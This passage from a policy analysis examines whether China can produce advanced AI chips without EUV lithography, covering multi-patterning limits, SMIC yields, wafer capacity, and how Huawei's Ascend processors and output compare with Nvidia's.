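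Triolo's forecast for EUV is much closer to his opponents' than the word "failed" suggests. He outlines three possibilities for 2029 and 2030. In the one that best fits Huawei's present plans, Chinese EUV is still not ready for production by 2030, and low yields and high costs continue to limit the country's most advanced chips. In the optimistic one, EUV prints a few layers on pilot lines around 2030. In the last, it arrives well after 2030. His article also describes a faster best case, with small numbers of chips in 2027, but he calls it speculative, and it relies on unverified reports from unnamed industry observers.

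Supporters who only want to gain time can therefore accept that the lead will end, as long as it lasts at least a few more years. The argument is a bigger problem for those who want an "enduring lead".

### Many adequate chips instead of a few excellent ones

Some critics think the allies are defending the wrong lead, because China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Triolo calls comparisons between individual processors "increasingly misleading", because memory, software and the links between chips also determine what a whole system can do.

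A smaller die is less likely to contain a defect, so a larger share of the dies on each wafer work, but each one does less computing. Huawei can recover some of this loss in its Ascend 950 processor with more memory and faster connections. Answering questions from millions of users is easy to divide among such chips, because a company can send each question to a different group of processors. Training one large model is harder to divide, because the processors must constantly exchange results, and the links between them can limit how fast they work.

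This argument qualifies step 1. Computing power still gives a country an advantage, but the chips that supply it do not have to be the most advanced. The argument also weakens step 3, because a ban that holds back China's best chip may not hold back its AI industry as much.

Supporters of denial can accept nearly all of this and draw the opposite conclusion. If quantity matters most, the number of immersion machines in China becomes more important, because each one adds to the number of chips the country can print. This counts most against ASML's policy, since a generation gap does not limit quantity. Large numbers of weaker chips also need more high-bandwidth memory, which Triolo names as one of the main limits on Huawei's plans. Whether quantity can make up for quality therefore depends on how many working chips China gets from its wafers.

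### The facts in dispute

The disagreement between supporters of denial, ASML and those who expect the lead to end comes down largely to these questions:

1. **What can a fab make with immersion machines alone?** ASML treats the age of its machines as a safe distance. Supporters of denial think that they are good enough to make dangerous numbers of AI chips.
2. **How many advanced chips does China produce, and how far behind are they?** The answer bears on whether the controls have already failed and whether quantity can replace quality.
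3. **Can China maintain its foreign machines and then replace them?** Fouquet expects the machines to keep running without ASML, and the forecasts for Chinese immersion machines run from 2027 to the mid-2030s.
4. **Do controls bring Chinese substitutes forward, and by how much?** ASML's case depends on this more than on anything else.
5. **Will the allies apply the same limits?** Supporters of denial hope to persuade or compel them, while Triolo doubts that Japan will go along, because it depends on Chinese rare earths.
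6. **How reliable is production in the United States and allied countries?** The answer affects how much any extra years of advantage are worth.

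## What can be made with immersion DUV machines alone

Immersion machines can print lines close enough together for a "3 nm" chip. The hard part is doing it on many layers of the same wafer and still getting enough working chips to justify the expense.

### The resolution limit

ASML gives the standard formula for the smallest detail a lithography machine can print. For a pattern of parallel lines, it is:

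smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, counting the line and the gap beside it, and the half-pitch is half of that. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but the water in an immersion machine raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the photoresist and the design of the mask, which is the master copy of the pattern. Engineers can lower k1 with various tricks, but never below 0.25 for a single exposure. At that limit:

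- Immersion DUV prints a half-pitch of 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nm, or a pitch of about 71 nm.
- EUV prints a half-pitch of 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 = 10.2 nm, or a pitch of about 20 nm.

Fabs do not quite reach these limits. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, puts the smallest pitch for one immersion exposure at 80 nm (a half-pitch of 40 nm). *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (2026) gives a minimum pitch of 26 nm for standard EUV machines and 16 nm for the newest, which have an aperture of 0.55. A standard EUV machine can therefore print lines about three times as close together as an immersion machine.

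### Multi-patterning

The finest wiring on a chip runs just above the transistors, and in recent processes its pitch is far below 80 nm. The simplest way to make such fine wiring is to expose the layer twice. The fab prints and etches every other line at a pitch of 80 nm, coats the wafer again, then prints the missing lines in the gaps, which gives a pitch of 40 nm. A third exposure could in principle reduce it to about 27 nm, but each new set of lines has to land exactly between the old ones.

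Self-aligned double patterning avoids that problem by using the thickness of a film to set the distance between lines:

1. The immersion machine prints a row of temporary ridges at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. A deposition machine covers the ridges with a thin, even film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces, which leaves a thin wall on each side of every ridge.
4. The fab dissolves the ridges. Two walls now stand where there was one ridge, so the pitch is 40 nm.
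5. Another etch copies the pattern of walls into the layer below.

In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the fab treats the walls as new ridges and repeats steps 2 to 4. This halves the pitch again, to 20 nm. "Quadruple" refers to the number of lines, since the machine still exposes the ridges only once.

The method produces only long, straight, parallel lines. Circuits need wires that stop and start, so the fab has to cut the lines with further exposures. David Fried of the software company Coventor told Semiconductor Engineering that quadruple patterning with three sets of cuts could take 60 operations. Designers also have to use only straight wires. *Exploiting Challenges of Sub-20 nm CMOS for Affordable Technology Scaling* (2015) lists this restriction as the main drawback of self-aligned methods, while repeated exposure allows freer layouts but costs more and is prone to misalignment.

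The table compares these limits with what each class of chip needs. The 7 nm figure and the estimate of what SMIC would need for a 5 nm-class process come from *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), for which the research firm SemiAnalysis cut open and measured chips. The 3 nm figure comes from *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (2026), which used a process from the Belgian research centre imec. TSMC's 3 nm process may differ.

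| Class of chip | Pitch of the finest wiring | With immersion | With EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | About 40 nm | Double patterning | One exposure |
| 5 nm | About 35 nm on several layers | Quadruple patterning on those layers | One exposure |
| 3 nm | 28 to 36 nm | Quadruple patterning | One exposure |

An immersion machine can make everything in the table. With quadruple patterning, it can even print straight lines closer together than a standard EUV machine can in a single exposure. SMIC already uses quadruple patterning for the finest wiring in its newest process, N+3, where Ahmad and Wagner measured a pitch of 32.5 nm. Intel's far more advanced 18A process has so far shipped with a pitch of 36 nm. Its wiring can be looser because Intel has moved the power lines to the back of the wafer.

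TSMC showed in 2018 that 7 nm chips can be made without EUV. Its first 7 nm process used only DUV machines, and it added EUV in a later version called N7+. SMIC's 7 nm chips repeated what TSMC had already done commercially, though TSMC had unrestricted access to foreign machines and the engineers who support them.

Forecasts for 5 nm were more pessimistic. Semiconductor Engineering reported that immersion lithography might need octuple patterning at that node, which people in the industry almost universally considered a nightmare. But the pitches SMIC has reached, and those it would need next, suggest that quadruple patterning is enough.

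### Why errors accumulate

Multi-patterning depends on good overlay, the alignment of one exposure with another. Suppose a fab uses two exposures to make 20 nm lines separated by 20 nm gaps, and the second exposure lands 4 nm too far right. The gaps will alternate between 16 and 24 nm. Wires on either side of a narrow gap are more likely to touch, and a connection from the layer above may miss its wire.

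Self-aligned patterning removes this error from the lines but not from the cuts. It also adds another error, because any unevenness in the ridges or the film changes the width of the lines. In SMIC's finest wiring, Ahmad and Wagner found widths alternating between about 21.5 and 24 nm, and trenches that narrowed towards the bottom much more than those in the layers above. Some narrowing helps copper fill the trench, but they attribute the degree of narrowing mainly to the tight pitch.

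Extra steps also mean more chances to spoil a chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Fab Challenges*, Samuel Wang, then an analyst at the research firm Gartner, counted about 50 lithography passes for a 28 nm chip and more than 80 for a 7 nm chip made with immersion alone. Suppose each pass, with the etching and deposition that go with it, leaves 99 percent of the dies unharmed. Then 61 percent would still work after 50 passes, and 45 percent after 80. A fab can make up for the extra passes by reducing the defects each one causes, but this takes time and practice.

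A fab typically needs 1 to 1.5 days for each masked layer, according to Semiconductor Engineering. That comes to roughly 40 days for a 28 nm wafer, 80 to 85 days for 7 nm and perhaps 100 days for 5 nm without EUV. ASML's Michael Lercel said EUV could save at least a month at 7 nm. Engineers who change an early step in a 100-day process must wait more than three months to see how it affects finished chips. They can test some steps separately, but they still learn more slowly than engineers with a shorter process.

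Immersion can be cheaper than EUV for a single layer. *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* rates quadruple patterning as "medium" in cost and EUV as "high", because EUV machines are so expensive. Immersion loses this advantage when a layer needs many cuts, or when the extra steps ruin too many dies.

### Where the yield and cost estimates come from

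The American Enterprise Institute paper's figures for SMIC's 5 nm process, an extra cost of 40 to 50 percent and yields as low as 20 percent, are weakly sourced. They come from *SMIC Reportedly On Track to Finalize 5 nm Process in 2025*, an article by T0@st on the website TechPowerUp. The article quotes a social media post that summarises a note from Kiwoom Securities, a South Korean broker. The post gives the same extra cost but puts the yield at "roughly one-third", and the 20 percent figure does not appear.

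The extra cost figure probably comes from a *Financial Times* story from February 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, three people connected to Chinese chip designers said that SMIC's prices for 5 nm and 7 nm products were 40 to 50 percent higher than TSMC's, and that its 7 nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's. Later retellings presented the price difference as a cost difference and the 7 nm yield as a 5 nm yield. The difference between price and cost matters because a subsidised foundry can sell below cost.

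A Kiwoom analyst, quoted in a press report on the forum SemiWiki, expected SMIC's 5 nm yield to be less than a third of TSMC's, which was over 90 percent, and its price to be 50 percent higher as a result. But a third of the yield would triple the cost of each working chip. For a working chip to cost only 50 percent more, SMIC would have to process a wafer for half of what TSMC spends, which is hard to believe because SMIC's process is longer. If the 50 percent applies to each wafer instead, a working chip would cost 4.5 times as much. That agrees better with the engineers who told Asia Times that a 5 nm chip made without EUV could cost several times as much as one made with it.

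Some newer estimates are more direct. In *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, LaPedus collected several in 2025 from the investment bank TD Cowen and from Wang, who by then had his own consulting firm. Tsai and Li relayed another *Financial Times* report that year about Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip.

| Estimate | Process | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, in Asia Times | 7 nm | 50% |
| Engineers, in Asia Times | 5 nm | 30 to 40% |
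| Industry sources, in Tsai and Li | 7 nm, Ascend 910C | Nearly 40% |
| TD Cowen, in LaPedus | 7 nm | 60 to 70%, up from under 40% in late 2023 |
| TD Cowen, in LaPedus | "5.5 nm" pilot line | Under 20% |
| Wang, in LaPedus | 7 nm class | 46% for a phone chip, 25% for a large AI chip |
| Wang, in LaPedus | 5 nm class | 36% for a phone chip, 15% for a large AI chip |

TD Cowen's figure for the pilot line is the closest match to the 20 percent in the American Enterprise Institute paper. That figure is for a process still in testing, so it is weak evidence of yields after a year of production. A 20 percent yield had also circulated for an older 7 nm chip, the Ascend 910B, as the reader comments under Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* show.

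All of these estimates predate the first phones with N+3 chips, which reached the market in late 2025. The label "5 nm" also overstates N+3's transistor density. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of N6, TSMC's refined 7 nm process, and well short of the roughly 138 million of TSMC's 5 nm process. The research firm TechInsights had described N+3 as equivalent to 5 nm before it went on sale.

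### Why large chips yield less

Much of the disagreement over yields disappears once the size of the die is taken into account. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies that escape them is:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

Yield falls quickly as dies get larger. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70 percent, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. On the same production line, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of only 12 percent.

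Huawei's Ascend 910B measures 21.32 by 31.22 mm, or 665.6 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, its yield would be 18 percent. The same process can therefore have a yield of 70 percent for a phone chip and under 20 percent for a larger AI chip, so a yield quoted for "SMIC's 7 nm" is hard to interpret unless the chip is named.

Huawei appears to have adapted by using smaller dies. Its 2025 AI chip joined two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while the Ascend 950, its 2026 model, joins two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. At the same defect density, the formula gives the smaller die a yield of 35 percent, which means more than twice as much working silicon per wafer.

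The formula probably underestimates the yield of large AI dies. Defects tend to cluster, so they ruin fewer dies than they would if they were spread evenly. An AI chip also contains many identical cores, so a company can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that Huawei may have done this with the second generation of its Ascend chips, which has fewer active cores. Wang's estimates also fall much less steeply with die size than the formula predicts.

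Low yield does not necessarily make production impractical. Tsai and Li reported that a yield of nearly 40 percent made the Ascend line profitable for the first time. But a teardown of the 910C found processor dies made by TSMC, so it is unclear how much SMIC's own wafers contributed. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, judged that SMIC's advanced fabs could not survive without subsidies, but that the sums were tiny compared with what China has spent on electric cars, steel and solar power.

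### How many wafers the machines can process

Fedasiuk and Torres argue in the American Enterprise Institute paper that China already has enough immersion machines for Huawei's needs. They start with the 129 that ASML shipped in 2024 and estimate that about 90 went to China, because Chinese buyers took about 70 percent of ASML's DUV sales. Each machine can expose at least 275 wafers an hour. Running every hour of the year, one machine would make 2.4 million passes, and 90 would make about 217 million.

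The number of finished wafers depends on how many of those passes each wafer needs. The paper cites Wang's count of more than 80 lithography steps, then says that about a dozen critical layers must be doubled or quadrupled. But Wang's count was for immersion with multi-patterning, so it already included the repeats. Quadrupling 12 of the 80 steps would raise the total to 116 by counting many exposures twice.

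A lower count is also reasonable. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Fab Issues At 7nm And 5nm*, Peter Wennink of ASML said a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with immersion and 9 with EUV. He gave 6 steps for a 28 nm chip, which needs about 50 passes in total, so he must have counted only the critical layers. Cheaper dry machines can print many of the other layers.

Machines have to stop for maintenance and wait for wafers, so none runs at full speed all the time. The table shows how many million wafers 90 machines could process a year under different assumptions.

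| Immersion passes per wafer | Always running | Running 70% of the time | Running 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 (critical layers only) | 6.4 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 80 (every layer) | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 116 (with the double counting) | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month needs about 50 lithography machines of all kinds, according to a University of California, Berkeley, rule of thumb reported by Semiconductor Engineering. By that ratio, 90 machines could support about 1.1 million wafers a year, which is near the bottom of the table. The paper's estimate of "several million" wafers is therefore optimistic unless dry machines do much of the lithography.

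Fedasiuk and Torres's estimate of the extra machine time immersion takes holds up better. They think Chinese fabs need 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. If 9 EUV steps replace 34 of the 80 immersion steps, the total falls to 55. The immersion fab then needs 1.45 times as many steps, close to the lower end of their range.

### How many wafers Huawei needs

The paper gives Huawei's target for 2026 as 1.6 million logic dies, meaning the processor dies without their memory. A wafer 300 mm across has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, after allowing for the incomplete ones at the edge. The calculation then goes as follows:

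| | 20% yield | 50% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per square centimetre | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Working dies per wafer | 16 | 40 |
| Wafers for 1.6 million working dies | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Machines needed, with 80 passes per wafer and machines running half the time | 7 | 3 |

Even at the lower yield, Huawei would need only about 7 of the 90 machines that Chinese companies bought in a single year. Using the Berkeley ratio raises that to 8 or 9. Huawei would need all 90 only if yield fell to about 1.5 percent. So the paper's claim that China's machines can print Huawei's 1.6 million dies still holds, despite the double counting.

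SemiAnalysis reached a similar view in September 2025, estimating that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC to make millions of Ascend dies. It put SMIC's total capacity for 7 nm and better at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. The 100,000 wafers a year in the low-yield case would take up about 14 percent of that capacity.

The number of immersion machines does not limit Huawei at this scale. Epoch AI thinks the main limit is high-bandwidth memory. Deposition and etching machines could also run short before lithography machines do. Self-aligned patterning replaces exposures with deposition and etching, and a 7 nm process needs about twice as many of those steps as a 14 nm one.

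Because of this margin, even the proposed ban on servicing machines already in China would have to put more than nine-tenths of those 90 machines out of action to be effective, assuming that China could move the rest to its AI chip lines. China might not move them all, because they also make memory and ordinary chips that Chinese companies need, and some may not be accurate enough for multi-patterning.

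To match Nvidia, China would need about 1 million to 1.7 million wafers a year. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Nvidia will make in 2026 have as much computing power as 23 million of its H100 processors, a model from 2022. An Ascend 950 has about half the power of an H100, so China would need about 46 million of them. Each has two dies of 400 square millimetres, which makes 92 million working dies, and about 143 dies fit on a wafer. At the higher defect density in the table above, 38 percent of the dies would work and China would need 1.7 million wafers. At the lower density, 66 percent would work and it would need 1 million.

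That is roughly the full output of 90 immersion machines running half the time. China has several hundred, so in theory it might have enough, but it would have to take many of them away from other work. At this scale, the number of machines would limit production, and each additional machine from ASML would help raise that limit.

Money would be less of an obstacle. Wang estimated in 2016 that a 7 nm fab needs about $160 million of equipment for every 1,000 wafers a month. At that price, enough capacity to match Nvidia's processors would cost between $13 billion and $23 billion, not counting memory, packaging or the buildings. Prices have probably risen since, but the sum is still small next to China's public funding for its chip industry. A ban on new immersion machines therefore makes more sense as a way to stop China from matching American output than from making AI chips at all.

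### Where the route stops paying

Ahmad and Wagner outline two more generations that SMIC could make without EUV. The next, N+4, might reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process. SMIC would have to shorten the basic blocks of the circuit and use quadruple patterning on at least one more layer of wiring. Each change is plausible by itself, but together they would make N+4 harder than N+3 was. A later process, N+5, might reach 164 million by moving the power lines to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done. SMIC would need to thin the wafer and align new patterns on its reverse side. They expect shrinking beyond N+5 to become "increasingly unattractive".

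Using immersion DUV alone stopped being economical for TSMC soon after 7 nm, because it could buy EUV machines. SMIC cannot buy them, so it has to choose between developing a denser process and making more wafers on its existing one. Going from N+3 to N+4 would fit about 21 percent more transistors into the same area. If a 665-square-millimetre die shrank in proportion, a wafer would hold about 100 dies instead of 80. If N+3 has a yield of 50 percent and an N+4 wafer costs 20 percent more to process, N+4 would need a yield of at least 48 percent to match N+3's cost per working chip. New processes usually start with much lower yields than the ones they replace, so N+4 might cost more per working chip for several years.

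SMIC might still go ahead with a denser process, because it may use less electricity for the same work. Phone makers will pay extra for a chip that runs cooler and extends battery life. AI developers can more easily accept less efficient chips and buy more of them, especially where electricity is cheap. Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to stay on N+3 through 2027 and move to N+4 in 2028, which fits this reasoning.

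Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, which adds transistors without making them smaller. It intends to start with phone chips in 2026 and reach AI chips in 2030. Starting with small chips is sensible because both dies in a stack have to work, and smaller dies are more likely to. If Huawei bonded dies without testing them first, about half of the stacks would work at a yield of 70 percent per die, but only about 1 percent would at a yield of 12 percent. Testing before bonding would avoid most of this waste, though bonding can also fail.

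The size of the dies that Huawei orders should show whether making AI chips with immersion DUV alone is still economical. If its AI dies grow again after the cut to 400 square millimetres, defect densities have probably fallen, but if they keep shrinking, the yield problem has probably got worse. Teardowns can show how many layers of N+4 need quadruple patterning, and so how much more processing each wafer needs. Prices would help if they were for working chips and excluded subsidies, but no published figure meets both conditions. A new phone chip would prove little, since a process can have a good yield on phone chips and a terrible one on AI chips. The clearest sign that the method was no longer economical for AI would be a new SMIC process that Huawei used in its phones for years but never in an Ascend chip.

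## What China's factories produce, and how far behind they are

How far China lags depends on the measure. SMIC's best process is about five years behind TSMC's, and Huawei's best AI processor is a little over four years behind Nvidia's. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much total AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Progress on one measure may not bring progress on the others. For example, Huawei is making nearly twice as many AI chips in 2026 as in 2025, but its new processor contains much less silicon than the old one.

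### The process

SMIC has sold three generations of 7 nm-class chips. The first, N+1, appeared in 2022 in a bitcoin-mining processor. N+2 followed in a Huawei phone chip in 2023, and N+3 in another phone chip, the Kirin 9030, in late 2025.

Huawei's newest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out in October 2026 and apparently uses no process more advanced than N+3. A laboratory cut one open for the video channel Geekerwan and found two dies bonded together, according to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. The die that does most of the computing is made on N+3, and the one that holds most of the fast working memory is made on N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

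One can measure SMIC's lag by counting the years between each of its processes and TSMC's first volume production of similarly dense chips.

| SMIC process | First sold | Nearest TSMC process | TSMC's volume production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+1 | 2022 | N7, its first 7 nm process | 2018 | 4 years |
| N+2 | 2023 | Between N7 and N6 | 2018 to 2020 | 3 to 5 years |
| N+3 | Late 2025 | N6, a refined 7 nm process | 2020 | 5 years |
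| N+4 | Perhaps 2028, in AI chips | N5, its first 5 nm process | 2020 | 8 years |

The last row is a forecast, and it would improve if N+4 appeared in a phone first. Still, the lag seems to be growing. SMIC took three years to go from N+1 to N+3, while TSMC took about two for the equivalent step. The next step is harder without EUV.

TSMC has put three more generations on sale since its 7 nm process (5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm), and Samsung also makes 2 nm-class chips. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* describes N+3 as significantly less scaled than even the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, puts N+3 38 percent behind Intel's 18A in transistor density.

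For AI, the most relevant comparison is with TSMC's N3P, the process used to make Nvidia's newest processor, Rubin. N3P fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, twice as many as SMIC's N+3. Epoch AI expects that ratio to hold through 2030 because both companies will keep improving their processes.

Huawei's own figures make the gap look smaller. The company says stacking raised the density of its phone chips from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025 to 238 million in 2026, which would make them denser than N3P chips. But the 2025 figure is well above the 113 million that Ahmad and Wagner measured for N+3, so Huawei must be counting differently. It also divides the number of transistors in both dies by the area of one. A stacked chip takes up less room in a phone, but it needs about as much processed silicon as two ordinary ones.

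Stacking does help in other ways, because signals travel shorter distances. Huawei reports 41 percent lower power use and a 13 percent higher top speed. About 80,000 vertical connections run through the lower die and take up roughly 8 percent of its usable area. Chu (2026) reports in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* that only the most expensive of the three main Mate 90 phones has the stacked chip.

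### The chip

Huawei sells its current AI processor, the Ascend 950, in two versions with the same processor dies but different memory. The 950PR is for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The 950DT is better suited to writing the answer, when the chip has to fetch much of the model from memory again for each word or word fragment. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, often matters more for that work than arithmetic speed.

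| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with 4-bit numbers (quadrillion operations a second) | 2 | 2 | 13.5 | About 35 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 1.6 | 4 | 8 | 22 |

These figures are Epoch AI's, except the speed for Rubin, which is based on its estimate that Nvidia's lead in arithmetic will reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT at arithmetic but has only twice the bandwidth. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's customers get 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same bandwidth per dollar.

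Power use is harder to compare, because Huawei's published figures rarely cover whole installations. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a data centre in Inner Mongolia, projects that a new building there with about 76,000 950DTs will need 135 megawatts, or 1.8 kilowatts for each processor, including its share of the servers and network. An Nvidia rack with 72 B300s draws roughly 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts for each processor. The two chips therefore use about the same amount of electricity, but Nvidia's does five to seven times as much arithmetic.

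Analysts usually add up the computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does. One H100-equivalent is the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, Nvidia's B300 counts as about 2.5, Huawei's Ascend 950 as about 0.5, and its predecessor, the Ascend 910C, as 0.76.

The 950 scores lower than the 910C partly because its dies are smaller and partly because of how Epoch AI compares chips with the H100. The 910C cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits, where the H100 is slower than at 8 bits. This raises the 910C's score. The 950 can still be faster than the 910C on models that use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

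Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The current lag is longer by the measure used in the table of processes, because Huawei's Ascend 950 has not caught up with the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 960, should match the H100. Huawei says a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s will perform up to 8 quintillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 2 quadrillion per chip (杨, 2026, *2026华为全联接大会*).

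The first version of the 960 is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the second is due in the third quarter (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). If Huawei keeps to this schedule, it will match the H100 four to five years late. Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026), so an earlier launch does not necessarily mean more chips.

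### Foreign dies and foreign memory

Much of Huawei's output so far was designed in China but made elsewhere. The teardown that found TSMC's dies in a 910C also found high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. In 2024, Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo, in breach of American export controls. According to the American Enterprise Institute paper, most of the 800,000 Ascend chips that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 came from TSMC wafers. Huawei's shipments through 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how many AI chips SMIC can make.

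Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. Each Huawei 910C needs eight stacks, so this supply would have been enough for about 1.6 million chips if Huawei had received all of it and wasted none. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

China's HBM industry is just starting, and its products are about two generations behind the best. To make HBM, manufacturers must thin memory dies, stack them and connect them vertically, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. It expects that to rise to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

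The HBM shortage explains why there are two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR probably uses cheaper memory, similar to the memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, but it is meant for reading prompts, which depends less on bandwidth. Huawei can then save its HBM for the 950DT.

Packaging is less of a problem now, but Huawei's plans will make it harder. The company wants the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to be four times as fast as the 950. Denser transistors would provide little of that gain, so other changes would have to make the chip more than three times as fast. Most of that would come from putting more or larger dies into each package. Every added die or memory stack is another part that can fail, and when a package fails, the working parts in it are usually lost too.

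China has a lot of experience in ordinary packaging, and its companies are buying machines for more difficult work. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in machines for bonding dies directly to each other, made about 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Meanwhile, TSMC plans for the area of its largest packages to grow about two and a half times between 2026 and 2028.

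### How many chips, and what share of the world's computing power

SemiAnalysis put SMIC's 2026 capacity at 60,000 advanced wafers a month, about three times what even Nvidia may need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, most of them with two very large dies. If a wafer holds 60 of these dies and 80 percent of them work, Nvidia needs about 20,000 wafers a month.

Huawei will probably make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, each with two dies of 400 square millimetres. Even at the higher of the two defect densities in the previous section, a wafer yields about 54 working dies, so Huawei needs roughly 3,300 wafers a month. That is under 6 percent of SMIC's estimated capacity. That estimate could be too high, and SMIC also has to make phone chips and supply other customers, but the margin is wide enough to suggest that memory, rather than SMIC's capacity, limits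 Huawei's production.

Estimates of AI chip output can be confusing because some count dies and others count finished processors. Huawei's reported target of 1.6 million dies, for example, is enough for only 800,000 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million finished processors, which agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report on Huawei's plans. It starts from the memory that Huawei can get and works out how many chips of each kind this allows:

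- 750,000 of the 950PR, without HBM
- 430,000 of the 910C, with HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 of the 950DT, with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 of the 950DT, with HBM smuggled in 2026

The smuggling figures are the weakest. Epoch AI infers them from unexplained jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the result highly speculative.

Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million are equivalent to 23 million H100s. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the gap at roughly 25 times. At the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's total is about 6 percent of Nvidia's.

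The American Enterprise Institute's estimate is lower, at 1 to 2 percent of US-led capacity. Separating what China can make from what Huawei can assemble with foreign parts makes the two estimates easier to reconcile, and the table does this with Epoch AI's numbers.

| Ascend chips counted, 2026 | Chips | H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 3.8% |
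| Only the 950, which relies mainly on SMIC's dies | 1,070,000 | 540,000 | 2.3% |
| Only the 950 without smuggled memory | 990,000 | 500,000 | 2.2% |
| Only the 950 with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 0.5% |

The middle rows are close to the American Enterprise Institute's range. Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips, and including the rest of the US-led industry would lower the share and bring the rows closer to that range. Huawei accounts for only about 80 percent of China's AI computing output, so adding the other Chinese designers would raise the share again, but by less.

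The bottom row helps assess a more extreme claim by the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. The claim is roughly right for chips with Chinese HBM. It cannot be right for everything Huawei makes, because a hundred times 880,000 is 88 million, nearly four times what Nvidia will produce in 2026.

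Fedasiuk and Torres's warning that Huawei is about to make advanced AI chips "by the millions" is also compatible with these numbers. Huawei may well sell two million processors in 2027, but if they are as fast as the Ascend 950, they would provide only as much computing power as one million H100s.

### Many weak chips against a few strong ones

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses the Ascend 910C, is the best-known attempt to make up for weak chips by using more of them. SemiAnalysis compared it with an Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell processors, each about three times as fast as a 910C.

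| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia rack | Huawei's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Arithmetic with 16-bit numbers (quadrillion operations a second) | 300 | About 180 | 1.7 |
| Power (kilowatts) | About 580 | About 140 | 4.1 |
| Kilowatts per quadrillion operations a second | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The power figure for Huawei assumes that each processor needs as much electricity as Epoch AI estimates for those at Horinger, about 1.5 kilowatts including servers and network.

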